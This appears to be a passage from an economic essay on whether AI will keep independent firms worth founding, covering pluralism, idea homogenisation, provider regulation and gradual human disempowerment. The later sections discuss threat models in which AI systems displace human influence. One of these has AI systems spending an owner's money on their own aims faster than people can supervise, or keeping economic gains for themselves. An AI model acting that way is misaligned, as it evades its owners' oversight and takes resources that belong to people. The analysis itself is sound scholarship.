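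AI can also make people work harder. Cowen argues that the reward for learning to use it early is so high that ambitious people, especially young ones, would lose too much by relaxing. He says he now writes fewer books but has made about 2.5 times as many appearances in person since GPT-4 came out, because he expects to compete through them. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) similarly finds that artists had so far changed their tasks more than they had lost work. Both cases resemble that of the illustrators who moved to other subjects. But if AI becomes good at nearly everything, fewer people will have better work to move to.

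### Money and other motives

Founders don't work only for money. Most receive nothing, yet many people give up good salaries to start companies. Some overestimate their chances. Others want to be their own boss, solve a problem that bothers them or become known for something.

The Pixiv data separate these motives a little. Illustrators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, cut their uploads by 14.3%, more than the average of 10.1%. Lost income, or the fear of it, probably explains much of that difference. But viewers also bookmarked illustrations less after the launch. Attention is a reward in itself as well as a way to find paying customers, so AI can discourage even people who never expected to earn anything.

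Photographers on Unsplash, which offers pictures for free, also seem to have cared about more than sales. In 2020 the site released 25,000 photographs for training commercial AI systems, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. A study by Peukert and colleagues, cited by Kim, Jin and Lee, found that photographers uploaded less after their pictures went into AI training. They may have resented the training, or feared for their paid work elsewhere.

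People who write free software often depend on attention too. Users who read the instructions and report faults may later become customers or help the makers find work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents choose and assemble the code for users. More people benefit from the software, but fewer know who made it. If makers are rewarded only through direct contact with users, fewer of them start projects, and society can end up worse off even though programming has become more productive. This result is theoretical, and it would change if companies paid the makers in another way.

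AI affects curiosity differently. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true gained from the proof. One who hoped to prove it first lost the chance, and one who wants to understand why it is true now has a proof of 17.4 million lines to study. It isn't clear which of these motives matters most to the young mathematicians in the survey. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters were losing their drive to do research, whereas Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post. Both reports may be describing the same survey answer. If the problem is a lack of jobs, universities could create more, but money can't easily restore the excitement of being first.

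People keep doing things that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and millions of people still play because they enjoy competing with other people, even when they play badly. A founder's satisfaction depends more on customers, because a company that sells a worse product at a higher price will close, however much its founder enjoys independence.

Labour-replacing AI would also make it cheaper to found a firm, because a founder who can't get a well-paid job gives up no salary. The hypothetical software venture, with $1m of spending and $1m of lost pay, would cost half as much. That could encourage people with savings to found firms for pleasure. But people who rely on wages would find it harder to save the $1m they would still need, and an investor who might once have lent it to them could have an AI start the company instead.

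## What is lost if a few AI providers do most of the inventing?

If a few model providers did most of the inventing, customers might well get better and cheaper products than they do now. But society could lose economic pluralism, in which many independent people and firms decide what to make and try. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic defense of pluralism. It argues against central planning by governments, but its reasoning applies equally to any small group that makes decisions for a whole economy.

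Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about short-lived opportunities. A central office can collect statistics but must lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to make such decisions. That person can learn enough about the rest of the world from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

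Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. AI's recent mathematical proofs are knowledge of that kind, so they do little to refute him. Many founders depend more on local knowledge. A nurse may notice that her ward loses an hour a day because two computer systems record doses differently. A model can't design a product for that ward until it has information about the problem.

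Hayek also wrote that people have aims "whose relative importance only these individuals know", which is a reason to value pluralism apart from efficiency. A provider that knew everything about the ward would still have to decide whether to solve the nurse's problem before somebody else's. When hundreds of firms make such choices, people whom one firm ignores can try another or start their own firm, but if there are only three, anyone all three ignore goes without, even if total output and average prices look good.

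### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* whether AI that can do all human mental work would undo Hayek's argument. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three first settle who owns the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds, with each party's share depending partly on what it could earn without the others.

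Because of this division, a manager who owns her café has more reason to learn local tastes. If negotiations with headquarters failed, she could run the café alone, and she would earn more if she knew those tastes well. Headquarters therefore has to pay her enough to keep her. If headquarters owns the café, she can't keep running it without them.

Central ownership may still be better, depending on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than only hers. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value she could still get by running her café without headquarters.

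In a made-up example, an extra hour of learning adds $60 when the manager and headquarters run only her café. If λ is 1.5, the hour adds $90 when headquarters directs both cafés. If α is 0.3, it adds $18 when she works alone. In the model, she gets half of what the hour adds when she works alone and a sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters. She also gets a third of what it adds when all three cooperate, but the totals here leave that out because it is the same whoever owns the cafés. If she owns her café, she gains half of $18 plus a sixth of $60, or $19. If headquarters owns both, she gains a sixth of $90, or $15.

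In general, the manager has more reason to learn under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition:

λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership of the cafés always gives headquarters more reason to invest. When the condition holds, it gives the managers more reason too, so central ownership produces more. If λ is 1.5, the condition holds when α is 0.1, which makes the right side 1.3, but fails when α is 0.3, which makes it 1.9. Even when the condition fails, central ownership may still produce more, because the extra effort from headquarters could outweigh the effort that the managers no longer make.

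### When AI records what the manager knows

So far, the example has assumed that headquarters can use what the managers know. Hayek thought it usually couldn't. If the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, headquarters can own both cafés but can't run the second without the second manager. Owning the second café then adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can do together, so she gains only $10 from her hour under central ownership. Headquarters has no more reason to invest than before. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is.

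| Where the knowledge is | α | Manager's gain if she owns the café | Her gain if headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the manager's head | 0.3 | $19 | $10 |
| In a form headquarters can use | 0.3 | $19 | $15 |
| In a form headquarters can use | 0.1 | $13 | $15 |

AI can move a business from the first row to one of the others by turning know-how into data. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's head office can now do better by analysing detailed sales records. Once knowledge can be transferred like this, whether local ownership is still best depends on λ and α.

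Headquarters also has to process the information it collects. If a chain has N similar cafés and headquarters can process K of them at a time, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés, λ at 1.5 and α at 0.1, the condition holds only if headquarters can process at least 74 of them. AI that can take in more information raises K, which makes central ownership more attractive even if nobody's knowledge becomes easier to record.

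But recorded knowledge goes out of date. Neighbourhoods change, and a manager with less reason to learn will notice less that is worth recording. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theory by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that raises a similar worry about society as a whole. When people learn about a problem for themselves, they also add to the general knowledge others use. AI agents weaken their reason to learn, so this shared knowledge grows more slowly and could gradually disappear. If that happened, a central system would also lose a source of knowledge it depended on.

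### What has happened so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and jobs in 1977, but a third in 2007. Other researchers have found that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

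These trends fit the theory, but they began long before general AI models, and large chains have other advantages, such as cheaper supplies. The trends are also better evidence about who runs existing businesses than about who invents new ones, since a central computer can decide when to bake cookies without inventing a new kind.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. AI may handle common cases well but fail on rare ones, where an experienced radiologist does better. A machine on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot, by law or by preference. Both expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but they allow that local decisions may be better in times of turbulence and innovation. That is a large exception for a question about founders, and it agrees with Hayek's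 view that economic problems arise only because things change.

The main reply to them, Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to market products and manage suppliers, while the manual already covers many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan stock as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

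In the café model, this means a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.1 to 0.3, the condition for central ownership would no longer hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but think the centre will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot.

An application firm is more independent than a café manager, but α is useful for thinking about its position too. A founder whose product stops working without one provider's model has a low α, however much they know about hospitals, but α is higher, and the founder has more reason to keep learning, if the product can run on an open-weight model or the founder can choose among several providers. Goldfarb also expects competing models to limit how far AI developers can centralise power, although a few providers already take most of what businesses spend on access to models.

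### Ten attempts or one

Even a company with all existing knowledge would not know which inventions would succeed. Suppose ten firms try different approaches to the same problem, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 35% (0.9^10), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten rely on the same judgement about what will work, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success is only 10%.

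The average number of successes is one in both cases, so an investor who owned a share of every attempt might see little difference. But ten independent attempts are far better for the public, which often needs only one good solution. A second battery that solves the same problem is worth much less than the first.

Having several competing providers instead of one helps, but less than it may seem. If three providers judge independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. Each would need about a 30% chance to match the ten firms.

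Large providers might make up for fewer attempts by spending more on each one. Some projects also can't succeed without a lot of money. If a new type of factory costs $1bn, ten firms with $100m each will all fail to build it, but one firm with $1bn might succeed. Concentration therefore does the most harm in fields, such as much of software, where nobody can tell beforehand which ideas are good but a small, cheap trial can show whether one works.

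Independent judgement also matters when people choose which ideas to fund. A founder who approaches ten investors, each with a separate 10% chance of agreeing, has a 65% chance of finding at least one who agrees. If one company decides for everybody, the founder has a 10% chance.

### Similar ideas from shared models

Ten firms with different owners may still rely on the same judgement if their founders all ask the same AI models what to make. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this by asking native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some wrote without AI, some received ideas from AI, and some came up with their own metaphors and used AI only to improve the explanations. Dong and Yakura then measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

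Among native speakers, average similarity was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 when AI supplied the ideas, but only 0.426 when people supplied the ideas and AI improved the explanations. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied set than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. So it matters whether founders use AI to choose a product or to build one they have already chosen.

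Independent judges gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had received AI ideas, so each writer had a reason to accept the help even though it made the whole set of writing less varied. Founders face a similar problem, because they can't see how many other people have received the same suggestion.

Some evidence suggests that this happens outside the laboratory. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics scientists studied.

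Deng and colleagues trace the problem partly to how developers train models. Each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a programmer will suggest different fitness products. A language model combines knowledge from the writing of millions of people, and separate conversations with it draw on the same pool. Within one conversation, its early ideas also influence later ones, so a list that starts with a smart gadget tends to contain more of them.

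Using several providers' models may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that models from different providers propose similar solutions, which lean strongly towards digital technology. If so, three competing providers could offer fewer than three independent judgements.

### How strong is the evidence?

Most studies measure similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which can confuse wording with meaning. Deng and colleagues found that this method gave two AI ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, a similarity of 0.71, but gave two human suggestions to eat more fruit only 0.37. People word the same idea in many ways, while a model uses much the same style for different ideas, so the method can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than AI's.

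However, differences in writing style don't fully explain why human ideas are more varied than AI ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people and from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then had all of them rewritten in the same style. The human ideas were still more varied. In the comparison where GPT-4 was first given some examples, 90% of the original gap in variety remained.

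Jiang and colleagues (2025) described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". In their main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many smaller groups as well. They also point out that the original paper had no human answers for comparison. People, too, might compare time to a river more often than to anything else.

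In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, even though the models came from three competing companies, and they don't claim to have shown that models are varied. Their stronger objection is that companies may not have to retrain their models to get more variety. The less common metaphors were already there, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

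Founders also have more reason to stand out than volunteers in an experiment. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) suggests that people with more to gain from standing out might counteract AI's tendency to make their work similar. It adds that many earlier experiments allowed little back-and-forth with AI, whereas a founder may revise an idea for weeks.

### More products, but how many new ideas?

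Studies of Product Hunt, the website for launching software, disagree about whether new products have become more alike. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that Cheng and Gao found that the share of distinctive launches, out of 291,314 examined, fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. The fall was larger in categories where AI could more easily help people think of ideas.

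Kim and colleagues, who found the rise in solo launches on the same website, also found that products there had become more distinctive, especially those made by one person. They counted a product as distinctive if few others launched that day had the same combination of category tags. By this measure, an AI note-taker for dentists and one for vets could both count as distinctive even if they did almost the same thing. Kim and colleagues also report that the increase in distinctiveness gradually faded, and suggest that similar tools may be leading founders to make similar products.

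Even if Cheng and Gao are right that the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%, the number of distinctive products may have grown, because the site had almost twice as many launches by 2025 as before ChatGPT. Out of 100 launches before ChatGPT, 25 would have been distinctive. At the lower share, 200 launches would include 32 distinctive ones, an increase of 28%. Launches have to rise by about 56% to make up for the lower share. In 2023 they had risen by only 40%, so the same calculation gives 22 distinctive launches, fewer than before.

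This is the best argument that cheap AI helps pluralism, and it fits the growth in new firms that Bena and colleagues found in industries exposed to AI. The calculation is rough, though, because a distinctive launch may not be a good product or a serious attempt to build a company. Cai and colleagues conclude from their Chinese data that AI has allowed more kinds of people to found firms but has not expanded innovation at the frontier.

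### Could one company make varied attempts?

A provider could try to produce the variety itself. Deng and colleagues asked models for ideas for fitness products, and in each conversation had the model take the perspective of a different ordinary person, such as a student who loves Zumba. They also told the models to write short titles first and then revise them to be less alike. With both instructions, the models' ideas were more varied than those of human participants.

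Dong and Yakura had less success using AI to imitate their human writers. They gave models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, but every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. The best model reached only 75.3% of the variety that people achieved without AI. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Dong and Yakura did not include the step of revising ideas to make them different. The results suggest that AI can produce variety, but that doing so takes deliberate effort.

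An AI provider could generate a thousand different product ideas in an afternoon, but it would still have to choose which ones to develop. It might reject those that threatened its existing products, as Arrow's argument about monopolists implies. If its managers decided that hospital software wasn't worth the trouble, the provider would drop a hundred ideas for it at once, though an independent founder could still pursue one of them.

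## Would fewer human founders contribute to gradual human disempowerment?

If AI providers or AI systems started most new firms, people could lose influence over much more than which products are sold. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity might slowly lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in one role after another, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They say little about founders, but their argument helps show what people would lose if fewer of them founded firms.

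### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People partly steer these systems, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need people to function, which keeps them useful to people even when nobody is steering them.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A café chain therefore has to sell coffee that people like and pay enough to attract staff, even if its owners care only about profit. Its customers can afford the coffee mainly because they have jobs. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer earn that money through wages, and companies would cater to whoever had it instead.

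Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families it recruits from risks a mutiny. These risks to the government protect everyone else, and an automated police force would remove them.

Culture has depended on people too, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response that disputes other parts of the paper, calls this a great point. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, but AI systems could keep spreading a harmful idea regardless of its effect on people.

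Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not repair a damaged economy, because harm can spread from one to the other as easily as repairs can. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both laws and public attitudes. Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this replaces the money people lost, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

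In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI doesn't have to lead to either outcome. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

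### What founders add

Having fewer founders would probably cause only a small direct loss of income. The Census Bureau's forecast for October 2026 implies that Americans start about 334,000 firms with employees each year, or roughly one for every 500 workers. If all those founders took jobs instead, most people's incomes would hardly change at first.

The larger loss would be a way for outsiders to gain power without permission from those who already have it. A nurse who dislikes her hospital's software can complain to the company that makes it, but the company can ignore her. If she starts a rival firm, she only needs to win enough customers. Their money lets her build more and perhaps pay for a campaign to change the law. Customers who never start a firm also benefit, because the older company has to treat them well enough to keep them.

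Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people who start outside the elite drive much of the change in the world, since those in power have little reason to disturb arrangements that suit them. They expect outsiders to lose this influence once AI can do what exceptional people do. Their best case is a richer, "unprecedentedly static" version of Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but people without capital can't affect the wider world.

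Kulveit and colleagues come close to discussing human founders in a few places. They expect investors to favour AI-driven firms because copying software is much cheaper than training people. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills that AI may soon have. Someone who gives up law for this reason will not found a legal software firm ten years later, even if AI turns out to need a lawyer's help.

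| Step in the argument | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people less well once they no longer need them | Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine |
| States that live off AI have less reason to foster human innovation | Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine |
| Society becomes static when outsiders can no longer succeed | Drago and Laine |
| A fall in founding removes one way for people to regain lost influence | An inference from both works |
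| Model providers' market power could cause that fall before AI replaces most workers | An inference that neither work makes |

If model providers drove out founders while most people still had jobs, companies would still need workers and governments would still need those workers' taxes. A few people would hold too much power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. Labour-replacing AI, however, could disempower people even in an economy full of new firms, if AI systems ran them all. Having fewer human founders is therefore unlikely to cause gradual disempowerment by itself, but it would make the process harder to reverse, because fewer people would have the money, skills and customers to build an alternative.

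### Why a state might stop supporting founders

Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of those in charge. A state that relies on taxes from a varied economy gains from good schools, fair courts, small firms, competitive markets, and a safety net that makes taking risks less frightening.

Suppose a government spends $10m on loans and advice for new firms. The firms add $50m to the country's income, and a 30% tax on that brings in $15m. The government comes out $5m ahead, even if nobody in it cares about founders. Now suppose AI-run companies would have supplied the same products and paid the same tax without any help. The founders then bring in no extra tax, and the government saves $10m by ending the programme.

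Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. A government that can sell oil has less need for a skilled population to tax. In the online discussion of *The intelligence curse an essay series*, the post announcing their work, they add the example of nineteenth-century Peru, which sold seabird droppings, or guano, as fertiliser. The income let the state abolish other taxes and put off building a modern tax system.

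They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and because it will not run out, a state that relied on it would not have the same reason to develop other industries.

### How good is the comparison with oil?

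The resource curse is uncertain, and Krugman describes it as "familiar though controversial". Frankel, in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, reports that across 113 countries from 1970 to 2024, a country where fuels and minerals made up half of exports grew by an estimated 0.9% a year less than one without such resources. But Frankel lists several possible causes, including unstable prices that discourage investment and booms that draw the economy away from other export industries. Neither requires a government that neglects its people, so the slower growth is only weak evidence for Drago and Laine's explanation.

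They use research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two oil states to show how much politics matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109.

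Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, since surveillance and armed drones could stop a revolt before it began.

Norway is the best-known exception. It put its oil income into a fund now worth over $1.7tn, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit its government, which was already democratic, capable and largely free of corruption when the country found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. One reader of the announcement objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions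 were responsible.

If Masi and Ricciuti are right, established democracies have some protection. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) similarly cites the public funds of Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth. It suggests an AI fund could draw on royalties, licence fees or public shareholdings, and urges governments to act before AI companies' contracts and profits become entrenched.

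But Norway has not faced the situation that Drago and Laine fear. By their figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue. Norwegians kept their jobs, paid taxes and could still found firms. Their experience is encouraging because it shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but nobody has yet seen what a democracy does when it hardly needs its citizens' work.

### Were people ever in control?

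The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the whole argument. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions have never completely satisfied people, and note that markets still support human trafficking. Democracies can also fall short. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost.

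If institutions already serve most people badly, AI has less room to make them worse. But Gilens and Page's finding also suggests that votes alone give people limited influence, which would make it more important to protect their value as workers, customers and founders.

Cowen also argues that a lone individual has always been powerless against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies rarely unite this way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so either, especially across rival countries. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues don't assume one. If ten competing companies each replace their staff with AI to keep up with the others, the staff lose their jobs even though the companies never agreed to anything. Competition protects the individual in Cowen's example mostly because somebody wants their work or their money,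 so companies would have little reason to compete for a person who has neither.

He also notes that people were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums, and he expects AI to have many human owners who keep one another in check. Cheap open-weight models do help outsiders start firms. But three providers still take nearly all of what businesses spend on access to language models, so the technology has spread much more widely than the income from it.

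### Could people keep control as owners?

If people own the AI-run companies, they might live off the profits and still decide what the companies do. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares these owners to the aristocrats who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had the wealth to buy into the new industries, but they lost their dominance over one or two centuries because most of the growth went to new firms. Investors today could miss growth in the same way, because they can buy a fund that holds every large listed company but not one that holds every startup.

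Suppose existing companies are worth $100tn and ordinary people own all of them through such funds. Over 20 years these companies double in value, while new ones grow from nothing to $600tn. The funds' owners become twice as rich, but their share of total company value falls from 100% to 25%. Something similar already happens. Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, people who could invest only in listed companies could share in its growth only indirectly, through companies such as Amazon and Alphabet that owned part of it.

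Readers of Millidge's essay disputed the history, some saying that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich and others that only a tiny fraction of noble families kept their fortunes. A deeper weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. AI systems would replace humans as owners only if they kept some of the gains for themselves. Millidge thinks they might, because human investors can't predict well enough which ventures will be valuable, and so can't claim the whole surplus.

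*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about companies that AI systems would run for human owners. The profits from automation have to go somewhere, and an owner has a clear reason to stop an AI from spending the company's money on its own aims. But the owner has to notice the spending first, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely.

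Even if people stay in charge of every company, very few of them may own much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that labour is naturally spread widely, since everyone has one brain and nobody can collect more. People can accumulate capital without limit, and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated. Founding a firm is one of the few ways to turn work into a large amount of capital, so this inequality would be harder to escape if fewer people founded firms. But founding has never been a reliable escape, since most founders of venture-backed startups receive nothing.

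Giving everyone an AI to represent their interests might help people invest and bargain. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* supports the idea but argues that people will still need institutions designed to protect their influence. It adds that purely economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. Someone with plenty of shares and an honest AI adviser could still spend the money on things that AI-made entertainment had led them to want.

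### Could voters stop it?

People who lose their jobs can still vote and demand limits on AI or support for human founders. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, perhaps long before AI reaches the abilities they fear. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden political break, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

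The argument that humans will gradually lose power has a serious gap, because people have often restrained technologies and industries that threatened them. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance but think competition will weaken it. A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying. They don't consider the loss of human power inevitable, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and international agreements.

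Founders could affect which side wins. When many independent firms have money, some will oppose a law that favours the largest company, and they can pay for lawyers and campaigns. If a few AI providers replaced those firms, voters would have fewer wealthy allies. This too is an inference, and independent firms may well join the providers in opposing rules that would cost them all money.

### What would count as early evidence?

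Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much AI spends without supervision. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money, and would take a shift towards the revenue pattern of oil states as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

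A change in government revenue would be weak evidence of disempowerment unless governments also changed how they behave, as Norway shows. Neither work offers a test of the part of the argument about founders, so that part still needs one.

| What to watch | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | A long fall as AI spreads | Little change even in industries that use AI heavily |
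| Government revenue and spending | More revenue from AI companies, less support for schools and small firms | More revenue from AI companies, with equal or greater support |
| Large young firms | Most belong to older companies or people who were already rich | Many belong to founders who started with little |
| Popular limits on AI | Companies evade them or governments drop them | They last, even when they cost money |

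Some signs of disempowerment may appear while people still do most of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work fits human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while a person is still nominally in charge. A founder who lets a model choose the product, the customers and the price might be an example.

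A useful measure would be how many new firms grow large, take customers from the model providers and are still independent ten years later. The total number of new firms would be less useful, since most of them may be too small to challenge anyone. Successful sales of startups are also hard to interpret. Cursor's founders proved that outsiders can still become rich and powerful, but their product now belongs to SpaceX, itself a model provider.

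## Which rules could keep independent firms worth starting?

Most proposed rules for model providers would change only one or two of the factors a founder weighs, such as the chance of success or the share of the value the founder keeps. Even a rule that works would therefore leave some firms not worth starting.

| Rule | What it mainly changes for a founder | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
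| Neutral access to models | Chance of success | Draft text in the US, and no such duty on OpenAI or Anthropic in the EU |
| Limits on using customers' data | Chance of a copy | Applies to a few large platforms in the EU |
| Merger control | Price of the firm in a sale | In force, but some deals may avoid it |
| Separating models from applications | Chance of a copy or of unfair treatment | Not law in the US or the EU |
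| Support for open-weight models | Cost of leaving a provider | Under discussion, with limits proposed for Chinese models |

### Equal terms for similar customers

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a neutrality rule for the US Congress. Without good reason, an AI provider could not charge a customer more than similar customers, give it slower service or make it wait longer for a new model. The provider's own applications and the firms it has invested in would count as customers. The provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as this did not become a way to discriminate.

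The draft also bans fees for switching to another model and makes providers publish their prices, discounts and policies on refusing service. It would bar providers from serving their own affiliates first when computing power is scarce. In a similar case cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company put a startup's access to leading chips behind that of a model provider it had partnered with.

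In the hypothetical $100m venture, a 5% chance of success gave the founder an expected payoff of $5m for a cost of $4m. Suppose there is also a one-in-four risk that the provider cuts the firm off and ruins it. The expected payoff drops to $3.75m, and the founder does better to stay in a job. A rule that halves this risk raises the payoff to about $4.4m, which is above the cost again. But the rule does not stop the provider from launching a rival product, so it does little for a founder who mainly fears being copied.

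English courts have applied a similar duty to inns since at least the fourteenth century, and American law later extended it to railways and telephone companies. But in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the latest American neutrality rules for broadband because the regulator lacked the authority to make them. That ruling is a good reason to prefer an act of Congress to a new FTC regulation, as Ramzanali and Rajan do. They also consider lawsuits, which would have to proceed one provider at a time, and voluntary promises, which companies have little reason to make.

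In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler were still urging Congress and the states to act. Existing antitrust law offers little help because, as Brookings explains, even a monopolist can often legally refuse to deal with a competitor. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that Congress never passed, would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products. In March 2026 Brookings thought such a law was unlikely in the political climate of the time. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new agenda. That makes AI legislation more likely, but it could easily address jobs or safety without covering application firms.

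Brookings also doubts that a provider does much harm by cutting off a customer while several others sell comparable models. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has real power for a few months after a major release. Being cut off during those months could harm a startup whose customers can leave in a day.

A more serious objection is that neutrality could weaken the incentive to build better models. Besanson, who proposes a similar rule, shows that perfectly equal service is not the best target if providers invest partly because they expect to profit from their own applications. Besanson suggests tolerating a service gap of 10% to 15%, a range chosen by judgement. Some tolerance is needed anyway because nobody can measure such gaps exactly.

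The American draft also has gaps. It does not define "similarly situated" customers, so a court would have to decide whether Cursor was still similar to other coding firms after SpaceX bought it. It makes exceptions for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, but not for American rivals that might train their own models on a provider's answers, which providers say they fear. Its ban on selling a model together with products the model does not need could, if read broadly, stop Google from including Gemini in its office software.

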